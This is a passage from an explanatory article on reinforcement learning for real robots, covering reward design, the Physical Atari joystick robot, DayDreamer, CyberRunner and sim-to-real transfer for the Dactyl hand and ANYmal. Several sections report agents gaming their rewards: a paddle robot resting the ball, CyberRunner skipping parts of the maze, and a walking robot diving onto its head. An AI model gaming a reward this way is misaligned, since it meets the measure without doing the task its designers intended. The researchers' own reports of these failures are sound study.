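As α rose, their simulated robots broke the limits less often, but too high a value soon made them worse at the task. An agent can also learn from recordings of an existing controller instead of experimenting. The same researchers found that D4PG, a strong actor-critic method, learned nothing useful on any of four tasks when it had only recordings. A method built for recorded data did reasonably well on two of the tasks and failed on the other two.

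### Who keeps the score?

An Atari emulator supplies the score, but a robot has to get its reward from sensors. Zhu and colleagues cite laboratories that fixed a sensor to a door or tracked objects with a motion-capture system. Such equipment gives an accurate reward but has to be reinstalled in each new room. In Zhu and colleagues' own system, a person supplies pictures of the finished task, and a network learns to tell success from failure. This is much less work, but in the table above it raised the number of samples needed with resets and exact positions from 200,000 to 700,000.

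Even with perfect sensors, someone has to decide what to reward. A table-tennis robot rewarded only for winning a match might never win one in its working life. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, but agents find ways to collect these without doing the task. Kober and colleagues give the example of a paddling robot whose reward depends on how close the ball gets to a desired height. Many of the solutions it can settle on involve resting the ball on the paddle and lifting the paddle. They add that a robot rewarded for hitting a table-tennis ball very hard may score well but damage itself.

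A reward may also have to balance speed, energy use and wear, and engineers often discover other requirements only after the agent fails to meet them. Most benchmarks report average reward, which can hide these failures. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out in their 2019 list that a factory needs a policy that works on every robot, not just on average.

### Drift, noise and continuous movement

A robot's dynamics change with temperature and wear, so a policy may need to keep learning for as long as the robot is in use. DQN's replay buffer relies on old transitions still describing the environment, but some of them become out of date as the robot's gears and joints wear.

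Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured this weakness in simulation by training policies with D4PG and then changing one physical property, such as the length of a pole or the friction of a foot. In many cases the policy failed completely. When they varied the properties during training instead, wider ranges slowed learning more. Both results suggest that a policy trained in one fixed body learns the particular properties of that body.

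Noisy or broken sensors hide part of the state. In the same study, sensors that occasionally stuck at their last reading did less harm than sensors that dropped out and sent a zero, at least at low levels of disruption. This makes sense because the last reading is usually close to the truth and zero may not be. Agents can often recover hidden information from memory, as DQN does with its stacked frames.

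Q-learning compares the available actions, which is practical when a game offers a short list of them. Robot movement is continuous, and dividing each of an arm's seven motor commands into ten levels would still give ten million combinations. Policy-gradient methods don't need a list, so this is one of the easier conditions to do without. A robot's stability may matter more than its number of action dimensions. In the simulated tasks, a four-legged robot with 12 action dimensions learned faster than a two-legged one with 6, probably because it was less likely to fall over.

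### Several small problems at once

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined these difficulties in one experiment. They trained D4PG and another leading method, DMPO, on four simulated tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, and walking with two-legged, four-legged and humanoid bodies. Each agent trained for 30,000 episodes, with five runs per task.

The mildest combination delayed actions and observations by three steps each, so six steps passed between an event and the agent's response. Rewards came ten steps late. Actions and observations contained a little noise, and sensors had a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for a step. The agent also received ten meaningless extra inputs, and one physical property varied between episodes. Each of these difficulties alone had left performance close to the best possible.

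| Task | D4PG, normal | D4PG, mild difficulties | Loss | DMPO, normal | DMPO, mild difficulties | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 860 | 482 | 44% | 859 | 464 | 46% |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 48% | 978 | 474 | 51% |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 21% | 998 | 568 | 43% |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 89% | 788 | 1.3 | over 99% |

Under the hardest combination of difficulties, D4PG lost 72% of its return on the four-legged walker, 87% on the cart and pole, 94% on the two-legged walker and over 99% on the humanoid. The difficulties also changed how the two methods compared. On the four-legged walker, they were almost equal under normal conditions, but D4PG was well ahead under the mild difficulties.

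Difficulties added one at a time varied greatly in how much they reduced performance. Longer delays to actions or observations reduced it on every task. Delayed rewards had little effect on most tasks until the delay reached about 100 steps, because the agent could still connect a late reward to the action that earned it. The humanoid was again the exception. Extra meaningless inputs slowed learning slightly but mostly left final performance unchanged.

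These losses partly overstate the problem, because neither agent had any protection against the difficulties. Including pending actions in the state, for example, might have recovered some of the loss from the delays. An agent can also lose much of its score to real-world conditions and still be the best controller available, since the alternatives face the same conditions. In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) found that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms were competitive with hand-written rules on a set of realistic simulated tasks.

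### What can engineering remove?

Some of these difficulties come from how laboratories build their experiments, and others come from the physical world. The table separates the two kinds and lists games that also lack each condition.

| Condition | What engineers can do | What remains on a robot | Games that lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment waits | Use faster computers, act before learning, add pending actions to the state | Signals and motors need time | Live StarCraft II and Dota 2 matches |
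| Automatic resets | Build reset machinery, alternate tasks with exploration | Some changes are irreversible | None of the four |
| Free copies | Reuse data, buy more robots, train in simulation | Each robot runs at normal speed | None of the four |
| Exact reward | Add sensors, learn from pictures of success | Somebody must decide what counts | Dota 2, in part, because OpenAI added rewards for progress |
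| Harmless failure | Limit speed and force, add a safety controller | Trying new actions carries some risk | None of the four |
| Fixed dynamics | Maintain the robot, keep learning | Parts wear and temperatures change | Dota 2, which its publisher kept updating |
| Clean, complete observations | Use better sensors, give the agent memory | Wear and contact forces are partly hidden | StarCraft II and Dota 2, which hide much of the map |
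| A short list of actions | Use algorithms for continuous actions | Larger machines have more movements to explore | StarCraft II and Dota 2 |

Reinforcement learning succeeded in Dota 2 even though the game lacks five of the eight conditions at least in part. But OpenAI Five dealt with hidden information and thousands of possible actions by playing an enormous number of games, which required resets, copies and harmless failure. All four games provide those three conditions, which a single robot lacks. Success at handling hidden information after centuries of play may therefore not carry over to a robot that has to handle it after a few hours.

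## Can a robot learn by trial and error in real time?

Robots have learned in a few hours or less to walk, steer a marble through a maze and play Atari games, without practising in a simulator first. In each case, people had to supply something that a game provides automatically. The Atari robot offers the closest comparison with games, because researchers know how learning algorithms perform on the same games in simulation.

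### A joystick, a camera and a screen

Javed and colleagues, who include John Carmack and Richard Sutton, built two devices for their Physical Atari project. The first is a small computer that runs an Atari emulator at 60 frames a second and shows the game on a five-inch screen. The second, the *Robotroller*, is a 3D-printed frame with three servos (motors that turn to a commanded angle). One servo pushes an ordinary Atari joystick left and right, another pushes it up and down, and the third presses the fire button. A camera watches the screen and sends 30 pictures a second to a desktop computer that runs the agent. The system costs less than $1,000 to build.

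The agent gets all its information about the game through the camera. Square markers, similar to QR codes, sit at the corners of the screen so that software can find the picture and straighten it. Of two more markers, one shows whether the latest reward was 1, −1 or 0, and the other changes whenever a new reward arrives, so that the software can count both when two arrive in quick succession. An earlier version read the score off the screen, which Keen Technologies describes as the trickiest part of the project. The team had to drop some games, such as Yar's Revenge, which doesn't display its score most of the time. The markers solved this problem, but most robots have no screen that displays their reward.

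To measure the delay, the researchers displayed a marker that stood for a particular joystick command and started a timer. The robot saw the marker and moved the joystick, and the timer stopped when the joystick's electrical signal changed to that command. Most movements took about 165 milliseconds, which is similar to a person's reaction time, and the fastest took 123. The game advances about ten frames in 165 milliseconds. These measurements don't include the time a neural network needs to choose a command.

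### What changed from DQN

Like DQN, the agent estimates the value of actions, uses a replay buffer and a target network, and makes 15 decisions a second, though many of the details differ.

| | DQN (2015) | Physical Atari agent |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 84 × 84, grey, last four frames | 128 × 128, colour, running average of frames |
| Recent commands | Not an input | Running average, given to the network |
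| Rewards counted in each target | 1 | 12 |
| Transitions in each update | 32 random | 4 newest and 12 random |
| Target network refreshed | Every 10,000 steps | Every 32 frames |
| Share of random commands | Falls to 10% | Fixed at about 1.6% |

The running average of recent commands gives the network roughly the same information as an exact queue of pending actions, but nobody has to specify the delay. The agent also describes each command by its vertical direction, its horizontal direction and whether it presses fire. "Up" and "up-right" share part of their description, so what the agent learns about one can help with the other.

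Recent commands also indicate where the joystick was a moment ago, which a network can't determine from the screen alone. This matters because a real joystick passes through other positions on its way to the one the agent chose, and can trigger commands along the way. The slides for Carmack's 2025 talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, mention unwanted sideways shots in the game Atlantis.

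Including 12 rewards in each target probably helps with the delay too. At 30 frames a second, the 165-millisecond delay lasts about five frames, so a target with one reward would end before the command reached the game. A target with 12 rewards covers 0.4 seconds, including about seven frames in which the command could affect the game. Javed and colleagues did not test these changes one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

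### Repairs

The early Robotrollers kept breaking. Screws worked loose, and the researchers secured them with thread-locking compound. The plastic gears in the servos wore down, so they switched to more expensive servos with metal gears. On one robot, the plastic part connecting a servo to the rest of the machine snapped, and they replaced it with a metal one on all three servos.

Then the joysticks began to wear out, even though people use the same model for long periods without trouble. The servos' factory settings made them move in jerks, which probably put too much stress on the joystick. The researchers changed the settings to make the movement smoother, but this meant that if something held a servo back from its target, the current could rise until the servo stopped working and somebody had to restart it.

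They solved this with a *high-current reflex*. A program constantly checks the current in each servo. If the current exceeds 1.2 amperes, the program commands the servo to stay where it is and switches off its turning force for a thousandth of a second. The reflex protects the servos even when the agent explores at random, so the agent does not have to learn to avoid overloading them. With the reflex and the smoother settings, the robot ran for weeks with the same joystick and no significant wear. Javed and colleagues suggest adding similar reflexes to other robots, though stopping a motor is a safer response for a joystick than for a robot balancing on two legs.

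### Six games and a second body

The agent learned without human help for about 145 hours in total, playing Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. It used the same settings for every game, with four or five runs of each, and improved on all six. Each run had three times the playing time that the Atari 100k benchmark allows.

Javed and colleagues report the average reward per step, not game scores or a comparison with people, so their results don't show how well the agent played by the usual Atari standards. In Pong, the average over the whole run was negative, which means the agent lost more points than it won. That average includes the first hours, when the agent was a beginner, but the evidence that it learned on the robot is still much stronger than the evidence that it played well.

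When the researchers moved the trained policies to a second robot of identical build, all six did worse, and the drop was largest in games that depend on precise timing, such as Pong. Javed and colleagues do not report whether they also trained policies on the second robot and tested them on the first, so part of the drop could have come from the second robot being harder to use.

Agents that kept learning after such a move improved again. The researchers tested this only on Pong and Kangaroo, for six hours on each robot, and two or three runs per game are too few to show how completely an agent can recover. Still, the result suggests a practical advantage of learning on the robot. In Pong, a learning agent can correct its timing, whereas a fixed policy keeps missing the ball as long as the mismatch lasts.

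### Carmack's case against turn-based Atari

Carmack had presented an earlier version of the robot at a conference in Edmonton in May 2025. In *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), Amii, the institute that organises the conference, summarises his view that AI researchers are too comfortable with turn-based simulations. In his notes, he wrote, "Reality is not a turn based game". Carmack wants to reverse the usual arrangement so that the environment runs continuously and calls the agent, which has to respond in time.

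His first concern is speed. Keen Technologies reports that good implementations of older algorithms can make 15 decisions a second on consumer hardware, while some newer algorithms that need less experience are orders of magnitude too slow. BBF is less slow, but training its published form still takes about three times as long as the play it learns from, so it would fall behind a live game.

The second concern is latency. According to Carmack, most older model-free algorithms get gradually worse as the delay grows, faster in Breakout than in Ms. Pac-Man, but many of the best recent ones fail badly. Keen Technologies names two kinds that do, world models that make predictions from the action just taken and methods that use *self-predictive representations* (SPR), such as BBF. In SPR, the network is also trained to predict its own internal description of future frames from the agent's actions.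 If an action takes effect several frames late, both kinds of method may link it to changes on the screen that it did not cause.

Carmack says a matching queue of delayed actions would recover much of the lost performance, but he thinks this avoids the problem. He wants algorithms that can cope with a delay without anyone measuring it for them first.

Physical Atari supports part of this argument, because a value-learning agent descended from DQN did learn with a delay of 165 milliseconds. However, the researchers included the agent's recent commands in its input, so it was not an ordinary older algorithm. They also did not vary the delay, compare the agent with one that had no delay, or try a world model or an SPR method on the robot. The claim that newer methods fail with a delay therefore rests on Carmack's account of his team's experience, for which he gives no scores.

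Javed and colleagues also leave open whether learning on the robot is better than training in simulation first. They propose comparing both with learning from human play, and want to see how policies trained on hundreds of millions of simulated frames perform on their robot.

A small personal project, *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot*, shows how much work the simulation might need. Its developer trained agents to play Pong in simulation and then had a general-purpose robot move an arcade joystick, which took about 300 milliseconds. A simple queue modeled this poorly because it delayed the commands but still let the simulated joystick jump from up to down in one frame, whereas a real one has to pass through the middle. The developer therefore made the simulated joystick hold its old position, pass through neutral and then reach the new one, with timing based on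 about 1,100 measurements.

Training took about 3 million steps with no delay, 50 million with a constant delay and 500 million with a variable one. At normal speed, 500 million steps would take more than six months of play. Only PPO learned under the variable delay, and its average winning margin in simulation fell from about 20 points to 14. On the real robot, the policy found a position from which it could win almost without moving. This shows that simulation training can produce a winning policy for a slow robot, but there is little evidence about whether the policy could react to the ball. The developer did not train an agent on the robot for comparison.

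### Learning on other machines

Other researchers have tried direct learning on machines whose movements are harder to control. Bi and D'Andrea (*Sample-Efficient Learning to Solve a Real-World Labyrinth Game*, 2023) describe CyberRunner, which tilts a wooden maze to roll a marble past its holes. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (*DayDreamer*, 2022) trained four different robots, and Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (*A Walk in the Park*, 2022) taught a four-legged robot to walk indoors and outdoors. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (*The Open Ant*, 2026) designed another four-legged robot for reinforcement-learning research.

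| Robot | Time to learn | Result | Human help during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotroller (Javed and colleagues) | 5.5 hours per game | Improved at six games | None |
| Marble maze (Bi and D'Andrea) | 5.05 hours | Finished 76% of 50 runs | Put the marble back after every attempt |
| A1, four legs (Wu and colleagues) | 1 hour | Rolled over, stood up and walked | Moved the robot when it ran out of space |
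| A1, four legs (Smith and colleagues) | 20 minutes | Walked on each of five surfaces | Lifted the robot back into the training area |
| Open Ant, four legs (Lupu and colleagues) | About 1 hour | Walked back and forth | No resets needed |

The times are not a ranking, since the tasks and the amount of preparation differ.

### Practising in a learned model

CyberRunner and DayDreamer both use *Dreamer*, a model-based algorithm. Dreamer trains a *world model*, a network that compresses the sensor readings into an internal state and predicts the next state and reward for any action. MuZero searches a similar model before each move, whereas Dreamer uses its model to generate practice sequences, which are 16 steps long in DayDreamer. An actor-critic method can train the policy on thousands of these sequences at once while the real robot keeps moving. This gives the policy something like the practice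 it would get from many copies of a game, although mistakes in the model can mislead the policy.

Wu and colleagues started their A1 on its back. It rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and was walking after an hour. They then began knocking it over with a pole, and within ten minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. The published learning curve comes from a single run, and the times could vary between runs.

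Wu and colleagues compared Dreamer with other methods on the other three robots. With Dreamer, two robot arms learned in eight to ten hours to move objects between bins almost as fast as a person using the same controls. Rainbow, the strong Atari agent, learned only to pick objects up and drop them in the same bin. PPO, which was tried on only one of the arms, did the same. The researchers suspect that both methods needed more experience than they could collect. On a small wheeled robot, however, Dreamer did about as well as a good model-free method, so a world model is not always an advantage.

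One arm stood near large windows and had trained after dark. At sunrise, its performance collapsed because the camera images looked so different. It recovered after about five more hours of learning, less time than training from scratch would have taken. As with the second Robotroller, a change too small to bother a person disrupted the policy, and further learning restored its performance.

Bi and D'Andrea gave their agent more help with perception. Software extracted the marble's position and the board's tilt from the camera image, along with the next five points on the route and a small picture of the nearby walls and holes. They rewarded the agent for progress along the route. The agent could earn reward by skipping part of the maze, so they ended the attempt whenever this happened. They also mirrored the recorded experience in two directions, which gave the agent four versions of the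 maze to learn from.

CyberRunner's successful runs took 15.73 seconds on average, against 15.95 for the fastest human time on record. But it failed in 24% of its runs, often because it steered the marble very close to the holes to save time. An earlier controller designed without reinforcement learning finished the same kind of maze 75% of the time, so learning improved speed much more than the success rate. The researchers trained on the physical maze only once and tested their design choices in simulation, because repeating those tests on the machine would have taken too long.

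These results make Carmack's warning about world models look too broad. The arms in DayDreamer acted only once every half second or every two seconds, so a typical delay could fit inside one step. CyberRunner acted every 18 milliseconds, and its camera and motors probably took longer than that to respond, although Bi and D'Andrea did not measure the delay. Dreamer's model has a memory of earlier observations and actions, which may let it learn that a command takes effect later. The warning is more plausible for models that receive only the last few frames and the newest action.

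### Walking in 20 minutes

Smith and colleagues trained a robot to walk in less time than Wu and colleagues did with the same type of robot, and without a world model. They used a version of SAC that updates its critic 20 times for every action. This many updates on so little data can make the critic's estimates unreliable, so they added standard techniques that stabilise the network. Several such techniques worked about equally well in simulation. The updates also had to finish within the 50 milliseconds between actions. Their best program in one common software library was too slow, but a version in another library ran fast enough on a laptop.

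The robot learned to walk in all four runs on flat ground, each with fewer than 20,000 actions. It shuffled backwards at first, inched forward after five minutes, and took large but unsteady steps after ten. By 15 minutes it was walking more cautiously and staying upright. It also learned to walk on a foam mattress, a thick layer of bark, a lawn and a hiking trail, but it was trained separately on each, so the experiment does not show that a single policy could handle them all.

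The 20 minutes came after a good deal of preparation. The researchers used simulation to choose their settings, including a narrow range of allowed joint angles. Without that limit, the simulated robot made no progress. When the real robot fell, a policy from an earlier project got it back on its feet. The researchers also had to correct the reward, which at first measured speed in the direction the robot's body was facing. The robot learned to dive onto its head, because a body tipping over moves quickly in that direction. They changed the reward to count only speed along the ground.

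In DayDreamer, ordinary SAC learned to roll over within the hour, but not to stand or walk. This is consistent with the 20-minute result, because Wu and colleagues gave their robot a harder task, with no separate policy for getting up. We can't conclude much about model-free learning in general from the failure of one version of SAC. The number of updates, the allowed movements and the starting position may matter as much as whether the robot learns a model.

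### Fewer interruptions

Some later projects try to remove the remaining human work. The Open Ant, whose team includes two of the researchers behind Physical Atari, is a small physical version of the simulated Ant robot, a common benchmark. Its parts cost about $2,200. It runs on mains power so nobody has to change batteries, and its builders can 3D-print replacements for broken body and leg parts.

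Lupu and colleagues also chose a task that never needs a reset. An overhead camera tracks the robot's position p, and the reward at each step is the distance it has moved in the current target direction u:

r_t = (p_t − p_{t−1}) · u_t

If the robot moves two centimetres forward and one sideways, it earns a reward only for the two forward. When it walks out of a circle marked in the software, the target direction turns back towards the centre. The robot can therefore practise walking for as long as its motors last, without anyone carrying it back. It learned to walk in about an hour with either SAC or SARSA(λ), a much simpler method that spreads each correction over the agent's recent actions.

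Humanoid robots are harder to train unattended, because a fall can do more damage. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), researchers at Stanford University used a robot arm to train a humanoid. The arm supports the humanoid, detects failures, supplies rewards and returns it to its starting position. The humanoid learned a swinging movement from scratch in the real world, with little human help. For walking, the researchers started with a policy trained in simulation and used real-world training only to make the robot follow a target speed more precisely.

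## How did game-style training reach real robots through simulation?

Training on a real robot is slow and can damage it, but researchers can avoid both problems by turning the task into something like a video game. A program simulates how the robot and its surroundings would move, and researchers run thousands of copies of it at once. They then load the trained policy onto the real robot, usually without further training, in a step called *sim-to-real transfer*.

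Julian Togelius, a games researcher, thought simulation was the only sensible approach. In a tweet quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021), he wrote that physical robots are "not a reasonable way to do reinforcement learning". He overstated the case, since some four-legged robots have learned to walk on physical hardware in an hour or less, but robots trained in simulation have handled much more difficult terrain.

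### The reality gap

A policy trained in a simulator adapts to that simulator, including its errors. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the *reality gap* as the difference between the simulated and real systems in how things move and what the sensors report. Engineers usually try both to make the simulator more accurate, which is laborious and often impossible, and to train the policy to tolerate a range of conditions, which may make it perform worse.

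The main way to build in tolerance is *domain randomisation*. At the start of each episode, the training program draws new values for properties such as mass and friction, and the policy has to succeed without knowing what they are. If the range is wide enough, the real robot may behave like one more variation. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used these ranges to train a robot hand to turn a block:

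| Property | Range, relative to the calibrated value |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% |
| Masses of the block and the hand's parts | 50% to 150% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |

In one episode the block might be 40% heavier than the real one and 20% more slippery, and in the next it might be light and easy to grip. The program also delayed actions, added noise to the sensor readings and applied small random forces to the block, to imitate effects the simulator left out. A separate network learned to locate the block from simulated camera images with varied lighting, colours and camera positions.

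### OpenAI's robot hand

The project, called Dactyl, used a commercial five-fingered hand with 24 joints. The policy had to turn the block to a target orientation, and each time it succeeded, it received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

OpenAI trained the policy with PPO on the distributed system it had built for its Dota 2 agent, without modifying it. The system's 384 worker machines produced about two years of simulated experience an hour. OpenAI also gave the policy a game-like choice of actions by limiting each joint's command to 11 possible values, which worked much better than continuous commands. At each time step, the reward was the reduction in the angle between the block and its target orientation, with 5 added for reaching the target and 20 subtracted for dropping the block.

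The policy learned the task in about three years of simulated experience (an hour and a half of computing) without randomisation, and in about 100 years (50 hours) with full randomisation. To test whether the extra training was worthwhile, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained policies with parts of the randomisation left out and ran ten trials of each on the real hand.

| Training conditions | Median targets reached in a row |
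|---|---|
| Full randomisation | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical properties | 2 |
| No delays, random forces or other added effects | 2 |
| No randomisation | 0 |

Randomisation made the transfer possible, but the policy still did worse on the real hand than in simulation. The policy trained with full randomisation reached a median score of 50, the maximum, in simulation, while its ten trials on the real hand ranged from 1 to 50.

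The policy also needed memory. A network that carried information from one step to the next reached a median of 13 on the real hand, compared with 3 for a network without memory. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the contents of its memory could be used to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average. This suggests that the policy was adjusting to the particular block in the hand, as well as finding movements that worked for all the blocks.

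It was much less successful with other shapes. A policy retrained for an eight-sided prism reached a median of 5 turns in a row, and the researchers never got more than a few with a sphere. The hand broke repeatedly, and repairs often changed how it behaved. In a blog post about OpenAI's later work with the hand, Irpan (2019) wrote that "robot hardware is terrible to work with".

### The Rubik's Cube

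A Rubik's Cube is harder to handle than a block because its faces turn, stick and lock. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, could not simulate it accurately, so they relied on much wider randomisation. People had set the ranges for the block by hand. For the cube, the team used *automatic domain randomisation*, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

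1. Training starts with a single simulated environment, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. In some episodes, the program sets one property to the edge of its current range and records how well the policy does.
3. If the average result there is good enough, the program widens the range. If it is too poor, the program narrows it.

By the end of training, the simulated cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and its mass from 36 to 158 grams. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth. The researchers hypothesised that no network could memorise a separate solution for so many environments, so the policy would have to learn to adapt during use.

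The researchers found some evidence for this in simulation. The policy's first turn of the whole cube took about 5.6 seconds, and later ones took about 4. Part of the improvement probably came from a better grip, but the policy also slowed down when they erased its memory in the middle of a trial. When they disabled a joint, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined.

Training took several months and about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Akkaya and colleagues put OpenAI Five's total at 40,000 years.

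In the main test, the hand started with a solved cube and had to carry out a fixed sequence of moves that would scramble it, which is as hard as solving it. The full sequence had 26 quarter turns of a face, more than it takes to solve almost any scrambled cube, and the first half had 15. Each policy had ten trials.

| Randomisation during training | How the robot sensed the faces | First half | Full sequence |
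|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, several months | Cameras | 20% | 0% |

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's announcement misleading. Design News' *Rubik's Cube-Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* reports his main objection, that the hand had not learned to solve the puzzle. This is correct. OpenAI's paper states that an existing solving program chose the moves and the policy learned only to carry them out. Marcus also objected to the 20% success rate on the hardest cubes.

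The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* argued that a hand that doesn't drop things is a much greater achievement than a program that solves the cube. The timeline in OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube* supports this, since the team had solved the cube in simulation by July 2017, but a year later the real hand could still manage only a block. The best policy never completed the full sequence when it relied on cameras alone, which is a more serious limitation because ordinary objects don't have sensors inside them.

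It is also unclear how much disturbance the hand could tolerate. It still managed several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, but they did not measure how often it failed in these tests. BBC News' *Robot hand solves Rubik's cube, but not the grand challenge* points out that robots would have to cope with such disturbances to become common in homes and businesses.

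The hand is the clearest case of a training system transferring from a game to a physical machine. The hand's policy started from scratch, so it inherited none of the Dota agent's skill. That policy did transfer from simulator to robot, but it performed much worse on the robot, and the transfer was fragile. When the team retested the 2018 block policy a year later, its median had fallen from 13 to 2, presumably because the hand and its setup had changed. A block policy trained with automatic randomisation reached 42 on the same task.

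OpenAI closed its robotics team by July 2021. In *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021), co-founder Wojciech Zaremba recalled that the team had expected to get very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning. He still believed in the approach but thought it lacked some components needed for general intelligence. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* adds that the company moved to fields where data was easier to get.

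Other researchers still use the method, which now takes much less computing power. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) trains policies to handle objects in 16,384 simulated environments on one graphics processor, and randomises the hand's friction from 0.2 to 1.0.

### Learning to walk in a simulator

Simulation training worked better for legged robots. Hwangbo's team used ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 32 kilograms. Standard physics describes its rigid limbs well, but its motors are much harder to model because each one drives a joint through gears and a spring, and layers of software add delays.

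The researchers therefore trained a network to predict a motor's torque, or turning force, from the joint's recent velocities and position errors. For training data, they moved the real robot's legs in varied patterns for less than four minutes, which gave more than a million measurements from its 12 joints. The network's average error was 0.74 newton metres, against 3.55 for an idealised motor model that responds instantly. The researchers then used the network to model the motors in the simulator. The real robot could not take a single step without falling when it used policies trained with the idealised model, or with a conventional model that the team had tuned for over a week.

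They also trained on 30 versions of the robot, varying the masses of its parts by up to 15% and the positions of its joints by up to two centimetres. Learning to walk took nine days of simulated time, which an ordinary desktop computer ran in four hours. Learning to get up after a fall took 79 simulated days, or 11 hours of computing. They used the algorithm TRPO, a predecessor of PPO.

The real robot ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record, and eventually got up from all nine positions the researchers put it in. The same policies kept working for more than three months while the team changed the robot's equipment and fitted one motor unit with a much stiffer spring. These results are stronger evidence of policy transfer than those from the hand, though the walking tests were on flat ground.

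### Teacher and student

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, wanted the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross rough ground without cameras or laser scanners, which can give misleading readings in snow, water and dense plants. The policy had to infer the terrain from measurements of the robot's joints and balance. A policy trained on these measurements directly with reinforcement learning did not even learn to stay upright.

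They solved this by training two policies, one after the other. The first, the *teacher*, learned by reinforcement learning and received *privileged information* that only a simulator can supply, including the exact shape of the ground around each foot, the friction and the contact forces. Part of its network compressed this information into a short list of numbers, l̄. The rest combined l̄ with the ordinary sensor readings to choose an action, ā.

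The second policy, the *student*, received only what the real robot can measure, over the last two seconds. It learned to produce its own action a and its own list l by reducing this loss:

L = (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

The first term trains the student to copy the teacher's movements, and the second trains it to infer the teacher's information about the ground from the history of its own joints. During training, the student controlled the simulated robot while the teacher supplied the right answer for each situation. The student therefore practised recovering from its own mistakes, which a good teacher would rarely make.

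Suppose a front foot hits a step. The teacher's input includes the height of the step, so it lifts the foot over. The student isn't given the height, but its recent readings show that the leg stopped before reaching its commanded position. It learns to lift the foot high when it sees that pattern. The real robot did this too, although no one had programmed the response. Its left front foot rose at most 12.9 centimetres on flat ground, but up to 22.5 centimetres after hitting a step.

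Dactyl had used privileged information in a more limited way. Its critic, which is needed only during training, received exact data from the simulator, but its policy had to learn from noisy observations.

The simulator contained only rigid hills, steps and stairs, yet the real robot walked through mud, snow, running water and thick vegetation. On moss it averaged 0.45 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for one of the best earlier controllers. It climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres while carrying a 10-kilogram load, which the simulator had never included. Two robots used the policy in an underground robotics contest for four missions of an hour each, and it never caused a failure.

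These results show that a policy can transfer to conditions its simulator cannot represent. But this policy could only trot, and it adjusted a basic stepping motion that the researchers had designed instead of inventing one. It also could not see what was ahead, and Lee and colleagues write that it would walk off a cliff if commanded to.

### Thousands of robots on one processor

Policies that use measurements of the terrain ahead had taken 82 to 120 hours to train. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues reduced this to under 20 minutes by running both the simulator and the learning algorithm on one graphics processor, which avoided slow data transfers between chips. Their simulator, *Isaac Gym* (2021), can also run OpenAI's block-turning task.

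The program simulated 4,096 ANYmals at once. Each robot ran for 24 time steps, then PPO updated their shared policy, and this cycle repeated 1,500 times. The total was about 147 million time steps, or 34 days of walking for a single robot. PPO had learned little on Wu and colleagues' robot arm, but it worked well with this much experience, as it had in Dota 2.

Rudin and colleagues call their training schedule "game-inspired". Each robot starts on easy ground. If it walks out of its eight-metre square, it moves up a level, to steeper slopes or higher steps. If it covers less than half its target distance, it moves down. Robots that finish the top level go back to a random one, so that the policy can still handle easier ground.

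They also changed the standard Gym software to treat falls as terminated episodes and time-outs as truncated ones, which raised the total reward by 10% to 20%.

Their reward had nine parts, each multiplied by the length of the time step:

| Part of the reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded walking velocity | +1 |
| Matching the commanded turning speed | +0.5 |
| Taking long steps | +2 |
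| Bouncing up and down | −4 |
| Sudden changes in the commands to the joints | −0.25 |
| Rolling and pitching | −0.05 |
| Fast or jerky joint movement | −0.001 |
| Collisions of the knees and shins | −0.001 |
| Motor torque | −0.00002 |

The weights don't show the relative importance of the parts, because the quantities have different units. The first part is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity. If the command is 0.6 metres per second, a robot standing still scores 0.24, one moving at 0.3 scores 0.70, and one moving at 0.6 scores 1. So even a small increase in speed in the right direction immediately earns more reward.

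On the real robot, the policy climbed and descended stairs, but it was less robust than in simulation because the robot's laser scanner produced an imperfect map of the ground. The researchers limited the robot's speed to 0.6 metres per second and did not report success rates. Two years later, the robot in *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) used several learned skills to cross obstacles, including a platform 0.9 metres high.

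The training system also transferred well to other simulated robots, although Rudin's team had to train a separate policy for each. An older ANYmal and one carrying an arm needed no changes to the reward or the algorithm's settings. A smaller robot needed different motor settings and penalties, and the two-legged Cassie needed an extra reward for standing on one foot.

### Humanoids

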